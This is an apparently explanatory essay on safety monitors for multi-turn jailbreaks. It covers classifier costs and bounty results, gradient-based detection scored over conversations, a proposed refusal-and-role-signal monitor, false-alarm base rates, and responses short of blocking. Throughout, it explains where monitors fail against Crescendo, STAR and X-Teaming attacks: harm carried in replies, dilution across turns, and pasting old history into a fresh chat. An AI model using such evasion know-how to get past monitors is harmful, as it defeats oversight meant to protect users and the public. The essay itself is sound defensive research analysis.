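| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
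| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large. In Anthropic's summary, the final version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in security is less certain. The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers, but the counts are tiny. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would occur by chance about one time in four, or about one in seven for the final version. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between tests. I find the argument for reading both sides convincing mainly because doing so removes a disguise that demonstrably worked, not because of these rates.

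Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. In the 2026 paper's comparison, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the earlier two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

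### Which harms the classifiers cover

All of these tests concern weapons capable of mass casualties. The classifiers' rules wouldn't cover a role-play that ends in detailed cruelty, hatred of a minority or encouragement of self-harm, so the classifiers aren't designed to stop it. The headline results also combine every kind of attack, so they don't show how well the system handles escalation.

Developers can extend the method by writing new rules and training new classifiers. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists three areas in which Claude Fable 5's automated checks blocked requests at its launch in June 2026: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. These areas cover more than weapons but leave out most of what people write in dark fiction.

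### Gradient-based detection

A different kind of monitor looks at how a model's parameters would have to change for it to comply. GradSafe, a method designed for single prompts, pairs the user's text with a short agreement such as "Sure" and computes the gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that agreement more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients. The score for a text $x$ is

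$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(x, \text{Sure}),\ \mathbf{g}_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

where $\theta$ is a small set of parameters that matter for safety, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unlikely the agreement is, and $\mathbf{g}_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average gradient for known harmful prompts.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied this score to conversations. They scored the user's messages one at a time, in overlapping groups of two to seven, or all together, and gave each conversation the highest score of any group. The attacks were the 537 human jailbreaks that Scale released and 149 successful Crescendo conversations. For comparison, they used 2,000 real conversations of similar length from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs.

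The results below are AUC values. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Text scored together | Human jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B | Crescendo, Llama-3.1-8B | Human jailbreaks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three messages | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All user messages | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

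On Llama, the detector worked better when it scored each message separately than when it scored the history as a whole. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary conversations, it caught 51% of the human jailbreaks from single messages and 32% from the full history. The single messages come from the same conversations, so this isn't a comparison with ordinary one-message jailbreaks.

Sheta and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution, in which harmless turns add their own gradients and pull the total away from the unsafe direction. This explanation fits the human jailbreaks on Llama but, as they acknowledge, not the results on Qwen, where the full history did slightly better than a single message.

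Dilution also can't explain why the detector failed on Crescendo messages tested individually. The researchers' other explanation, that the detector never reads the model's replies, is more convincing. A Crescendo user writes neutral, formal questions, and the harmful material appears in the replies. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier designed to read replies as well, also did badly when the researchers gave it only the user's messages.

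The choice of harmless conversations affected the results even more than the amount of history. Against 183 artificial conversations about topics such as cooking and travel, the three-message version reached an AUC of 0.98. The best threshold for that test flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations but 90.9% of the real ones from WildChat. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates in WildChat and left them in. Even so, a detector that flags so many real conversations is useless, and this problem was not apparent from the artificial test.

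More conversation history therefore doesn't help every monitor. This method reduces the whole text to one direction, so irrelevant turns can hide the relevant ones. An exchange classifier is a language model and can learn in training which earlier turns change the meaning of the reply.

### Combining refusal and role signals

Li and colleagues, who built the STAR attack, suggest a monitor specifically for role-play. It would first check the opening one or two turns for a professional persona combined with a softened request. In later turns, it would check whether activations move steadily away from refusal while the link between the assigned role and the model's internal processing strengthens.

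Li and colleagues propose two signals because harmless technical discussions and creative writing also give low refusal readings, so a single threshold would either flag many of these conversations or miss the attacks. They say that harmless conversations don't show both changes at once, but they suggest the monitor as an implication of their findings and have not tested it.

I doubt that the combination separates attacks from fiction. A novelist who develops a villain over twenty turns would probably produce low refusal readings throughout and an increasingly strong link to the character. The novelist's refusal reading may not fall further once the scene is under way, but STAR's readings barely moved after the first turn either. The opening check has a similar problem, because a nurse who mentions her job and asks politely about overdoses also fits the description.

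The monitor could also miss attacks such as X-Teaming, which succeed while refusal readings stay clearly positive. The second signal would be hard to use in practice because Li and colleagues measure the link with mutual information, which is usually estimated from many examples, but a live monitor would need a version that works on one conversation.

The signals might still be useful as a low-compute first stage for selecting conversations to examine more closely. To find out, researchers would need to measure both signals in long, harmless role-plays with intense scenes and convincing villains, and report how often the monitor flags these conversations.

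### Why rare attacks produce many false alarms

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Imagine a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations produces

$$0.9 \times 100 = 90 \text{ catches}, \qquad 0.005 \times 999{,}900 \approx 5{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only about 1.8% of the monitor's alarms flag actual attacks. Catching all 100 attacks would raise that share to 2%, while reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 15%. When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms therefore improves the quality of the alarms more than catching a few more attacks does.

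A monitor that checks again after every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long conversation. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless conversation of 20 turns would trigger at least one with probability $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5%. The real figure should be lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text and their errors aren't independent. But a false-alarm rate measured on single messages can still badly understate a user's chance of triggering a false alarm during a long role-play.

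### Responses short of blocking

If 98% of alarms are false, blocking every flagged conversation would mostly punish innocent users. A second check is the best-supported alternative. For example, a slower monitor might reread the 5,090 flagged conversations, confirming 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirming 2% of the false alarms. That would leave 81 real attacks and about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real.

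The calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both react to menacing dialogue, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe and classifier worked well.

The two-stage system also ran on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

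Another response is to pass the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked and that Claude Opus 5 answers the flagged ones instead. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier's rules and reported about 85% fewer of these switches in its own tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests, but gives no figure for attacks the narrower rules might miss.

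Switching to a weaker model works when the danger comes from expert knowledge that the weaker model lacks. It would do little about a role-play that produces threats or hateful text, because a weaker model can write those too.

If a user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again. This helps people whose requests were flagged by mistake, but it also gives attackers feedback and another attempt. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any reply, including those flagged by its biology classifier, and says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. A developer can also investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the monitor, which might reveal an attacker who spreads a project over several conversations.

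A monitor could also move the user to a fresh conversation, which would remove the persona and every earlier reply. There appears to be no direct test of this. In the closest evidence, STAR still worked most of the time without its dialogue history, as did Scale's jailbreaks when condensed into single messages.

A restart should therefore help most when the model has drifted without an attacker, as in the long emotional conversations that Lu and colleagues studied. A novelist would lose the story so far unless the software carried over a summary, which could also bring back the character. An attacker could paste the old conversation into the new one.
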